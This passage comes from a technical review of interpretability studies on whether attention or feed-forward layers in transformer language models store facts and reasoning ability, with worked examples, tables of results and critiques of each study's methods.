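3. Attention heads in higher layers, working at the last token, draw on the enriched stream at "le" and add "Seattle" to the stream at "of".

To find the order of these steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, over several layers at a time. Blocking the relation's tokens harmed predictions at lower layers than blocking the subject's tokens did. To study the enrichment step, they projected the residual stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top words were related to the subject. Zeroing early feed-forward outputs reduced that count much more than zeroing early attention outputs.

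The third step may involve more than copying. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the heads extracting the answer often have weights that map subjects to their properties, like the heads that map countries to capitals in Elhelo and Geva's work. A head only has to move "Seattle" if the stream at "le" already favours it, but a head whose value and output matrices turn a representation of the Space Needle into "Seattle" holds part of the fact.

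### A score for each contribution to the answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, measured how much attention and feed-forward layers each add to the answer. Suppose a component adds the vector $u$ to the stream $h$ at the prompt's last token. Its score for the answer $w$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(u) = \log P(w \mid h + u) - \log P(w \mid h)$$

where $P(w \mid h)$ is the probability that vocabulary projection gives $w$ at that point, as if the model ended there. The component can be a neuron, a head or a whole layer. One run of the model provides everything the formula needs, which makes it practical for the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B.

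In a small example from the paper, the four words in a vocabulary have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 before a neuron adds anything. The first word, taken here as the right answer, starts with a probability of 0.03.

| Neuron adds to the four scores | Right answer's probability afterwards | Imp |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | less than 0.01 | −3.97 |

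The second neuron adds 3 more than the first to every word's score, but both have the same effect on the probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The third row shows the first neuron at twice the activation, and the fourth reverses the sign of that activation, as can happen in a gated layer.

The logarithm spreads credit more evenly over the layers. If two neurons each add the same vector, (3, 1, 1, 1), the first raises the probability by 0.17 and the second by 0.44, while their log scores are 1.81 and 1.19. When Yu and Ananiadou ranked Llama-7B's neurons by the increase in probability, the top ones all lay in layers 23–31. When they ranked them by log score, the top ones came from layer 17 upwards.

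They checked the score on questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, using 1,350 for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each question lowered the right answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large. Zeroing the ten neurons with the largest activations slightly raised that probability in both models, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that a neuron's activity is a poor indicator of its influence on the answer.

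### Neurons that add the answer and neurons that activate them

A neuron can matter without directly favouring the answer if it helps activate a later neuron that does. Yu and Ananiadou call the later neurons "value neurons" and the earlier ones "query neurons". These names are unrelated to attention's values and queries, so "answer neurons" and "upstream neurons" are clearer. An upstream neuron's score is the dot product of its contribution to the stream with the answer neuron's input weights. If an upstream neuron adds (2, 1) and the answer neuron's input weights are (1, 3), the score is 5, and the answer neuron becomes more active.

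The answer neurons were in the higher layers. Much of the activation of the feed-forward answer neurons came from upper-middle attention layers. Most of the activation of the attention answer neurons came from lower and middle feed-forward layers, acting at all positions in the prompt. When the researchers zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring upstream feed-forward neurons for each question, the right answer's probability fell by 95% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%, though random neurons are a weak control here too. The route from lower feed-forward layers through attention to the answer matches the three-step account.

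Most answer neurons gave readable lists of tokens when projected onto the vocabulary. For example, the list for one neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large includes country names such as Chile, Finland and Ireland. Few upstream neurons had readable lists, so vocabulary projection would miss most of them.

Yu and Ananiadou count each inner dimension of an attention head as an "attention neuron", with input weights from the value matrix and output weights from the output matrix. Models that compute the same outputs can differ in these dimensions, so the ranking of single attention neurons depends partly on which of these models training produced. The scores of whole heads and layers are not affected.

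### Six kinds of answer

The questions had six types of answer. For each type, Yu and Ananiadou added up the scores of all attention layers and of all feed-forward layers:

| Answer | GPT-2 large, attention | GPT-2 large, feed-forward | Llama-7B, attention | Llama-7B, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7.46 | 0.63 | 6.28 | 1.74 |
| Capital | 6.61 | 1.89 | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Country | 6.62 | 1.67 | 6.42 | 2.90 |
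| Month | 4.82 | 2.81 | 5.10 | 3.05 |
| Colour | 4.10 | 3.51 | 3.81 | 4.02 |
| Number | 2.75 | 4.70 | 2.22 | 5.60 |

Attention supplied 92% of the total for languages in GPT-2 large and 78% in Llama-7B, but only 37% and 28% for numbers. For capitals, attention's share was 78% in GPT-2 large and 54% in Llama-7B, so the split also depends on the model.

Related kinds of answers had high-scoring heads in common. For example, one head in layer 23 of Llama-7B had the highest score for languages, capitals and countries. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer (ten heads in Llama-7B) lowered the probability of correct answers of that kind by 48.2% on average, compared with 8.7% for unrelated kinds.

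Yu and Ananiadou concluded that both types of layer store knowledge. The scores alone don't show this, because they measure only what a layer adds at the last token. If a feed-forward layer adds "Seattle" to the stream at "le" and a head moves it to "of", only the head's score reflects it. Under the three-step account, attention scores for capitals would be high even if the heads stored nothing.

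A low feed-forward total can mean that large contributions for and against the answer nearly cancel. For language answers in Llama-7B, the positive scores of feed-forward neurons add up to 77.4, but the scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to only 2.5. Attention neurons' scores also partly cancel, with corresponding sums of 30.5 and 6.7.

### Early attention in Qwen-based models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, asked whether results from GPT models hold for other families. They tested 17 models: five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, and four models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen or LLaMA models further. The main text covers GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact statements that it completed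 correctly, and ran three tests at the subject's last token:

1. In the restoring test, they used causal tracing to measure the effects of attention and feed-forward layers separately.
2. In the severing test, they followed Meng and colleagues in restoring a clean state while holding attention or feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. A large drop in the restored effect means that the effect passes through that layer.
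3. In the knockout test, they used no noise. They zeroed the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers in five consecutive layers and examined the 50 tokens that the model then ranked highest.

For the knockout test, Choe and colleagues measured the share of the 50 tokens that fit the subject. They collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and counted a token as fitting if its similarity to any of those words was at least 0.7. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For example, "fight" matches "combat" (0.71), but "cinema" doesn't match "movie" (0.68).

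In the restoring test, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had the largest effects in early feed-forward layers, as expected from earlier work. The two Qwen-based models also had large effects in early attention layers. The knockout test gave consistent results. Zeroing early feed-forward layers sharply reduced the share of fitting tokens in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and zeroing early attention layers did so in the Qwen-based models.

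The severing test gave a different answer. To choose which layers to sever, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all layers have the same effect and approaches 1 if one layer has nearly all of it. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in four layers give 0.45. Attention's effect in the Qwen-based models was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. Severing the layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the restored effect by these amounts:

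| Model | Feed-forward severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this measure, the Qwen-based models depend on feed-forward layers about as much as LLaMA-3.2-1B does, and less on attention than GPT-2 XL.

### Why the tests disagree

Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the severing test. If one attention layer is blocked, information can still travel through others, whereas a feed-forward layer works on each token alone and has no such alternative route. They consider the knockout test more reliable because it zeroes several layers' outputs completely. But attention has alternative routes in every model, so this doesn't explain why severing it mattered more in GPT-2 XL than in the models where attention supposedly contributes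 more to recall.

The low figures for attention may also result from the test's design, which would make them weak evidence that early attention is unimportant. The experimenter repairs only one state, so later attention layers at the subject's last token still draw on the other, noisy tokens, and their outputs are already partly corrupted. Replacing such an output with a fully corrupted one may change little, even if the layer contributes a lot in a normal run. A feed-forward layer takes only the repaired state as its input, so severing it removes a much cleaner output.

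The knockout test also has a weakness, because it measures whether the top tokens relate to the subject, not whether the model answers correctly. Early attention has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" before any layer can identify the Space Needle. Zeroing early attention could prevent the model from identifying the subject, which would lower the share of related tokens even if attention stored no facts.

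Choe and colleagues repeated the restoring test on 100 statements with single-token subjects to check whether multi-token names caused the pattern. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, so combining the tokens of a name can't be the whole explanation. But an early attention output may restore the answer only by identifying the subject. A head that attends to the subject's own token could pass on a transformed copy of the clean embedding, and later layers could supply the fact.

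### How far the Qwen result extends

The larger models and the other variants fit the pattern only partly. Early attention mattered in the restoring test for GPT-2 large and in the knockout test for LLaMA-3.2-3B, though both belong to families that should depend on feed-forward layers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost fitting tokens when either type of layer was knocked out, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. Most Qwen models, however, followed the pattern in the knockout test. With 100 facts per model, and main-text models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is noise.

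None of the design features that Choe and colleagues compared separates the models that depend on feed-forward layers from the Qwen-based ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B are in different groups, but their feed-forward layers have similar widths (14,336 and 13,824). LLaMA and Qwen models both use grouped-query attention. The models that depend on feed-forward layers have between 512 and 1,200 attention heads in total, while the Qwen-based ones have either fewer (336) or more (1,920). Vocabulary size doesn't separate the groups either. LLaMA-3.2-1B behaves like GPT-2 XL, although its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is much closer in size to Qwen's 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,000.

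The families also differ in their training data, so the cause may not be architectural. The DeepSeek models built from Qwen generally behaved like Qwen, and the one built from LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, so DeepSeek's further training did not erase the pattern. But each started with both the architecture and the trained weights of its base model, so either could explain the pattern. Separating the effects of architecture and training data would require training both designs on the same text.

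Choe and colleagues recommend editing facts in Qwen-based models by targeting attention more than feed-forward layers. They did not test such edits, and Hase and colleagues' results on GPT-J cast doubt on the recommendation because a strong tracing effect hardly predicted where an edit would succeed.

### How an attention layer can store facts

Whether attention can store facts at all is a simpler question, and researchers have answered it with models that have no feed-forward layers. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives an example with one head that stores where three people were born and where they live. The head's value and output matrices together give each token a score for each possible answer:

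| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the name and the relation, so it averages their two rows. "Astrid born in" gives Malaysia 0 and Singapore 1, so the answer is Singapore. "Astrid lives in" gives Malaysia 1 and Singapore 0, so the answer is Malaysia. "Bernard lives in" gives Malaysia 1 and Singapore 2, so the answer is Singapore because Bernard's row outweighs the relation's. All six answers are correct, although Astrid's row is empty and no number in the table is specific to one fact.

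Equal attention cannot produce every set of answers. Suppose Bernard was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore, the reverse of Astrid. Then no choice of numbers in the table gives the right answer to all four questions about them. The head would need to put most of its weight on the name for some questions and on the relation for others. The query and key matrices make this possible because attention weights depend on pairs of tokens.

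Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, proved how many associations one attention layer can store in this way. An association links a sequence of tokens to the token that should come next. With $H$ heads of width $d_h$ and a residual stream of width $d$, some setting of the weights stores at least

$$H d_h + d$$

associations. With 20 heads of width 10 and a stream of width 10, that is 210, compared with 181 from the best earlier result.

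The proof treats the output matrices as a linear memory, much as ROME treats a feed-forward output matrix. For each sequence, the heads together produce a vector of $H d_h$ numbers. Because softmax is nonlinear, suitable queries and keys can make these vectors linearly independent for up to $H d_h$ sequences. Some output matrix then maps each vector to whatever output its sequence requires. The extra $d$ comes from the last token's embedding, already in the residual stream, which the proof treats almost like one more head.

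Trained layers did better than the guarantee. Dana and colleagues trained small models with a 50-token vocabulary to predict a next token for each of the 2,500 possible token pairs. Accuracy grew in proportion to the number of heads, as the formula predicts, but at a faster rate than it guarantees. Accuracy also grew roughly with the square of the head width, which the formula does not predict.

### Attention and feed-forward layers at equal size

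Dana and colleagues also compared an attention-only model with a model that had the same number of parameters but used a single head and a feed-forward layer. The attention-only model memorized more. The researchers attribute this to training, because the feed-forward layer was harder to optimize and had not reached its potential when the attention-only model finished learning. They still expect feed-forward layers to store more in large language models.

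Their expectation is based on theory. According to earlier work they cite, a deep transformer with feed-forward layers can store $T$ associations with a number of parameters that grows like $\sqrt{T \log T}$, while their own construction needs about $8T$. For 10,000 associations, the first expression is about 300, before any constant factor, and the second is 80,000. But a few hundred weights can hold that many facts only if each weight has very many digits. Trained models seem to store only a few bits per parameter, so this comparison is weak evidence about them.

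Wong trained 364 tiny attention layers on random sets of up to 200 facts, varying the width of the values separately from the width of the queries and keys. Widening the values improved memorization more than widening the queries and keys. At a fixed total number of weights, a layer could store more facts with wider values and narrower queries and keys. This fits the worked example, in which the value and output matrices hold the answers and every query and key weight could be zero.

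These results show that attention has enough capacity to store facts, but not where a language model that also has feed-forward layers stores them. In Wong's models, every name was a single token and the residual stream had at most 6 dimensions.

### Ablating feed-forward layers in larger models

Removing layers from a trained language model is a more direct test. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, zeroed the feed-forward outputs in a span of consecutive layers and measured the effect on each token the model should produce. With $P(a)$ for the answer's normal probability and $P_{\text{abl}}(a)$ for its probability after the ablation, the score is

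$$\Delta = \log P(a) - \log P_{\text{abl}}(a)$$

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The largest effects came from layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B, though the effect was spread more widely across layers in the Qwen model.

Ryu and colleagues also found that ablating feed-forward layers affected factual tokens more strongly than ablating attention layers did, and separated them more clearly from function words such as "the" and "of". This suggests that feed-forward layers contribute more factual content than attention layers, but zeroing a layer that only prepares the subject's representation would also lower the answer's probability.

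For feed-forward layers, the scores were high for names, numbers and answers and close to zero for function words. General damage to the model should have affected both, so this suggests that the layers do something specific to facts. However, function words are often easy to predict from grammar alone, so the model might still predict them after almost any damage, which could explain part of the difference.

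Unusually high scores were more frequent for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones. In one example, the feed-forward layers contributed strongly to "Finland" when the right answer was Estonia. A large feed-forward contribution can therefore indicate that the model is producing a factual claim, but it doesn't show that the weights hold the right fact. Ryu and colleagues treated very high scores as a warning sign and made a model less likely to choose tokens that had them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 44.4% to 48.5%. Most of the gain came from more informative answers, while the share of truthful ones fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.0%.

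## The separate attention matrices: queries, keys and the output projection

The experiments on attention so far treated a layer or a head as one unit. Two studies from 2025 make narrower claims, one linking queries and keys to contextual knowledge and the other linking the output matrix, often called the output projection, to reasoning. Both found large effects, but these have other plausible explanations. Another difficulty is that the numbers in a single attention matrix are partly arbitrary.

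### Very large values in queries and keys

In many current models, a few components of the query and key vectors are far larger than the rest. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls these components massive values. "Value" here means a number, not one of attention's value vectors.

Let $q_{i,c}$ be component $c$ of a head's query at position $i$. The size of that component over a whole text is

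$$M_c = \sqrt{\sum_i q_{i,c}^2}$$

and it counts as massive if $M_c$ is more than five times the average over the head's components. Suppose a head has width 128, with 127 components of size 10 and one of size 100. The average is 10.7 and the threshold 53.5, so the last component is massive. The definition for keys is the same.

Jin and colleagues found massive values in similar dimensions of the query and key vectors across the heads of a layer, although heads work independently. They found no such pattern in the value vectors. The pattern appeared in every model they examined that uses rotary position encoding, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use it. The massive values were present from the first layer on and were already there before the model applied the rotation. The rotation has no trainable weights, so training must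 have shaped the query and key matrices to produce them.

### Removing them while the model reads the prompt

To see what massive values do, Jin and colleagues replaced them with the average of all the numbers in the layer's queries or keys. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the answer, because disrupting both stages would have ruined its ability to produce text. As a control, they replaced the smallest components instead.

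They divided their tests into two groups. The contextual group had school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQUA), film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), and passkey retrieval, in which the model must find a number hidden in filler sentences. The parametric group had true-or-false questions about the locations of cities and about four other topics. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the replacement:

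| Test | Score from guessing | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | near 0 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 20 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 63.8 → 16.5 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, three lengths | near 0 | 100 → 0–9 | 100 → 0–2 | 100 → 0–9 |
| IMDB | 50 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 50 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 50 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
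| Art | 50 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 50 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 81.0 → 72.0 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrities | 50 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

The control changed most scores by less than one percentage point. Jin and colleagues concluded that massive values are crucial for understanding context and have only a limited effect on recalling facts.

### Problems with the comparison

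The damage to factual recall is substantial. If half the statements are true, guessing scores 50%, so Llama3-8B's score on art fell from 43.5 points above guessing to 14.0, a loss of about two-thirds. On cities, its margin over guessing fell by about a quarter.

Some of the contextual scores have the opposite problem of being too low. A model that guessed on every review would get about half of them right, but the three models scored between 2% and 11%, so they had evidently stopped giving usable answers. In the paper's sample outputs, for example, Llama3-8B continued the review or wrote another in the same style, and Gemma2-9B offered to help brainstorm a film. Llama3-8B's perplexity on the review task rose from 8.4 to 112.6. The AQUA scores are also below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and Jin and colleagues note that the model may give no response on the shortest passkey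 task.

The difference in damage may reflect length more than the kind of knowledge. The true-or-false prompts are a sentence or two long and need a one-word answer, whereas the contextual tests have long prompts, long answers or both. Forgetting the instruction could itself count as a failure to understand context, but the true-or-false questions also came with an instruction, which the models evidently still followed much of the time. Putting the city statements after 128 tokens of filler would help to separate the effect of length from that of the kind of knowledge.

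Long answers may also suffer because the model's new tokens have normal queries and keys, while the stored keys of the prompt still lack their largest components. Attention then has to compare altered keys with unaltered ones at every step of a long calculation.

The control is too weak to rule out general damage. If a query is (9, 1, 0.2) and a key is (8, −1, 0.1), the three components contribute 72, −1 and 0.02 to the attention score. Replacing the smallest component can hardly change the score, whatever that component encodes. A fairer control would change the scores by as much as the main experiment does, but through other components.

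Jin and colleagues' best evidence comes from prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. For instance, they told the model that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. With the real-world answer counted as correct, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B normally scored about 50%, but they scored clearly higher after the replacement. General damage should not raise a score, so the models seem to have lost the misleading sentence but kept the fact. However, they may have lost the sentence because it came earlier in the prompt than the question.

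They also compared three ways of storing a model's numbers with less precision. GPTQ, which gives large values no special protection, cut Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA to about 75% of its normal level but left factual recall almost intact. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which protect large values, preserved performance on both kinds of task. This fits the claim, but lower numerical precision could also hurt multi-step problems more than easy true-or-false questions.

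The split between factual and mathematical tasks disappeared in models without rotary encoding. Replacing the largest components in Jamba-1.5-mini lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and from 96.5% to 75.2% on cities, which tests facts. Jamba lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy on the facts (46%) than on the mathematics (31%).

### Large values as a signal of position

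From one token to the next, rotary encoding turns some pairs of a head's dimensions by a large angle and others by a small one. If a query pair and a key pair have lengths $\|q\|$ and $\|k\|$ and start at an angle $\phi$ to each other, then at a distance of $p$ tokens they contribute

$$\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(\phi + \theta p)$$

to the attention score, where $\theta$ is the pair's angle per token. Jin and colleagues found the massive values in slow pairs. They reasoned that slow pairs carry little information about position, so their large values must carry meaning.

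Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, gives them a different role. He found that the largest values tend to occur in pairs that don't complete a full turn within the model's context length. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that reads up to 2,048 tokens, one such pair turns by 0.001 radians per token, or about 117 degrees over the whole context. In one head he examined closely, this pair contributed about −35 to the attention score at distance zero.

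That contribution is almost constant within about 50 tokens of the current token, so removing the pair would make little difference to the attention weights there. Further away, the slow pair keeps scores down at certain intervals where the faster pairs repeat their cycle and would otherwise produce high scores.

A pair can stay below its starting contribution at every distance only if it turns by less than a full circle over the context length $p_{\max}$, so $\theta < 2\pi / p_{\max}$. In Phi-1, pair 10 turns slightly more than a full circle and pair 11 turns less. The largest query and key lengths jump sharply between those two pairs, as the bound predicts. Jonasson found pairs of the same type in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

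The slow pair also creates attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from nearly every position. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only the keys for the end-of-text marker and the first line break pointed in roughly the same direction as the head's average query in this pair. The pair lowered every other key's attention score, so those two tokens received much of the head's attention.

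On this account, replacing massive values damages attention in general by removing the sinks and the penalty on distant tokens, which would hurt tasks with long prompts most. The distance penalty explains little in the shortest passkey task, because a slow pair hardly rotates within 128 tokens, though losing the sinks could still matter there. Jonasson did not test how models perform without these pairs, so no single experiment has yet tested both accounts.

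### Attention heads in parametric tasks

The division between contextual and parametric tasks also looks different when researchers intervene on whole heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) used Jin and colleagues' two categories to study how models of about one billion parameters learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its parametric tasks included naming a country's capital or currency, and its contextual tasks included classifying hate speech.

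They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with ten correct examples. Then they inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The strongest effects were concentrated in a small set of heads for parametric tasks and were more spread out for contextual tasks. In most models, the two sets of heads overlapped little. Ablating the strongest heads also had a larger effect on parametric tasks.

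These heads may only signal to later layers which relation to use, such as "capital of" or "currency of", without supplying the answer. But the result still counts against any simple rule that attention handles context and feed-forward layers handle facts.

### The claim that the output projection is responsible for reasoning

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, looked for the matrix that enables a model to solve difficult mathematical problems step by step. They started with pairs of models, each consisting of an original and a copy that developers had trained further on examples of worked reasoning. Most pairs were a Qwen2.5 model and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model built from it.

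They first measured how much each type of matrix had changed, using the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two models' weights. The output matrix had changed second most in the pair with 1.5 billion parameters and most in all the larger pairs, up to 70 billion. At 14 and 32 billion, its change was at least twice as large as any other matrix's, even though the feed-forward matrices have many more weights contributing to the sum.

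Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original size. These relative changes formed a single peak around zero for most types of matrix, and two peaks only for the output matrix. But Shao and Wu clipped the relative changes to between −1 and 1, which could by itself create a peak at each end if many weights changed by more than their own size.

### Transplanting one type of matrix

A large change need not be an important one, so Shao and Wu transplanted matrices from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model. They tested the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition:

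| Matrices taken from the reasoning model | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2 | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 6 | 5,418 |
| Queries, keys and values | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

Transplanting only the output matrices brought the base model almost to the level of the reasoning model, without further training. This is the strongest result in the paper, though it is based on four extra problems in one pair of models. At 7 billion parameters, the same transplant made answers longer but did not notably improve accuracy. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalization layers, but transplanting those as well did not help.

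The failed transplants are weak evidence about the other matrices, because those matrices may not have been compatible with the base model's remaining weights. For example, the base model only repeated phrases about walking speeds when given the reasoning model's feed-forward matrices.

### Training with most of the model frozen

Shao and Wu trained only some of the weights in two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions. Every run also trained the normalization layers and both embedding matrices, because training otherwise failed to converge. These are the scores for the 32B model, in percent. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

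| Trained besides normalization | Trainable weights (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing trained | 0 | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embeddings | 1.5 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Embeddings, attention output | 3.2 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Embeddings, all attention matrices | 5.6 | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output matrices alone matched full training on AIME and ran more than three times as fast, but it achieved only a third of the gain from full training on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was similar at 14 billion parameters.

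No run trained the feed-forward matrices with attention frozen, which is the most important missing comparison, and no run trained only the value matrices. The results therefore show that changing the output matrices is enough for much of the improvement, but not whether changing the feed-forward or value matrices would work as well. The training set also had only a thousand solutions, which may have taught the model to use skills it already had. In that case, the new output weights could be drawing on knowledge stored elsewhere.

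### Disabling one matrix at a time

Shao and Wu zeroed each type of matrix in blocks 5–30 of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 blocks, and judged whether the model could still hold a conversation. It gave sensible replies when they zeroed the value or the output matrices, but wrote nonsense when they zeroed the query, key or any of the three feed-forward matrices. They conjectured that the output matrix is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other matrices for conversation.

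The seven results may have a simpler explanation, because the formulas for the layers show that they come from only three different interventions. Zeroing the value or output matrix makes the attention layer's output zero. Zeroing the gate, up or down matrix likewise removes the whole feed-forward output. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes all attention scores equal, so each head adds a plain average of everything up to the current token. The results suggest that the model can chat without attention in those blocks, but not without feed-forward layers or when attention mixes all tokens equally. The model still gave sensible replies when random numbers replaced the output matrices, but not when they replaced the value matrices.

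Shao and Wu call this evidence weaker than the rest. Their table of results comes from one conversation, although they saw similar patterns in others. They also tested only conversation, so the results don't show whether the model could still reason without its output matrices.

### Theorems learned in the feed-forward layers

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of training that Shao and Wu left out. They trained models on about 6,400 mathematical rules extracted from the MATH dataset's training problems, along with chains that combine several rules. Each entry states when a rule applies, which objects in a problem play which role, and what follows. For example, the model must learn to check that a triangle has a right angle before using the Pythagorean theorem.

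They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each chosen matrix. One version added these to all layers and the other only to the feed-forward layers. Averaged over the six mathematical tests they report, accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Before training | All layers | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
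| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.6 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

On MATH-500 alone, training all layers did slightly better in all three models. On GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, training only the feed-forward layers did better in three models that also accept images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 49.5% to 69.7% with only the feed-forward layers trained and to 66.9% with all layers trained, although the training data contained no images.

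Peng and colleagues infer that the feed-forward layers are the main store of mathematical rules. But they did not test training only attention, and Shao and Wu did not test training only the feed-forward layers. The two results are therefore compatible, because either part may be able to learn enough to improve the scores. The studies also differ in training data, models and training method, and stating rules may place different demands on a network than imitating long solutions.

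Even a complete set of runs would show only where training can add an ability. As with ROME's edits, success at one location is weak evidence that the model would normally store the ability there.

### Moving content between the two matrices of a product

A head's value and output matrices can be rewritten as $W_V M$ and $M^{-1} W_O$, for any invertible matrix $M$, without changing the model's behavior. But rewriting both the base model and the reasoning model with the same $M$ can greatly alter the changes Shao and Wu measure between them.

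Take a head of width one that reads one number and writes one number. Training changes its two weights as follows, and the second pair of rows shows the same models with the value weight multiplied by 4 and the output weight divided by 4:

| | Value weight | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After training | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.56 |
| Before training, rewritten | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
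| After training, rewritten | 8.4 | 0.9 | 7.56 |

The output weight changes more than the value weight in the original version (0.6 against 0.1), but less in the rewritten version (0.15 against 0.4). The relative changes are 5% and 20% in both versions. In wider heads, however, $M$ can also be a rotation that mixes dimensions, and then the relative change of each single weight can differ between versions, so neither of Shao and Wu's measures stays the same under every rewriting.

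Some changes can even move entirely from one matrix to the other. Suppose training only recombines the rows of a head's output matrix, turning $W_O$ into $(I+B)W_O$. Since

$$W_V\,\big[(I+B)W_O\big] = \big[W_V(I+B)\big]\,W_O$$

a change to the value matrix would have had exactly the same effect. If training instead lets the head write in new directions of the residual stream, the output matrix has to change, because no choice of $W_V$ can produce those directions. Measuring the change to the product, and how much of it lies in new directions, would be more informative than measuring the change to each matrix. In models where several heads share a value matrix, the same $M$ must apply to all of them, but the argument is otherwise the same.

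Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, point out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes training favour some equivalent versions of the weights over others. The large change in the output matrix may therefore be a real regularity of how people train these models, but it doesn't show what that matrix stores. The transplant test is less affected by the choice of version, because rewriting both models with the same $M$ leaves the transplanted model's behaviour unchanged.

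Rotary encoding restricts how queries and keys can be rewritten without changing the attention scores, but it leaves enough freedom to affect the count of massive values. For example, multiplying a query pair by 10 and dividing the matching key pair by 10 makes the query's values larger and the key's smaller, while all attention scores stay the same. No permitted rewriting can change the product of the two lengths, $\|q\|\,\|k\|$, so the finding that some slow pairs contribute unusually large terms to the scores holds under all of them, unlike the number of massive values in queries or keys alone.

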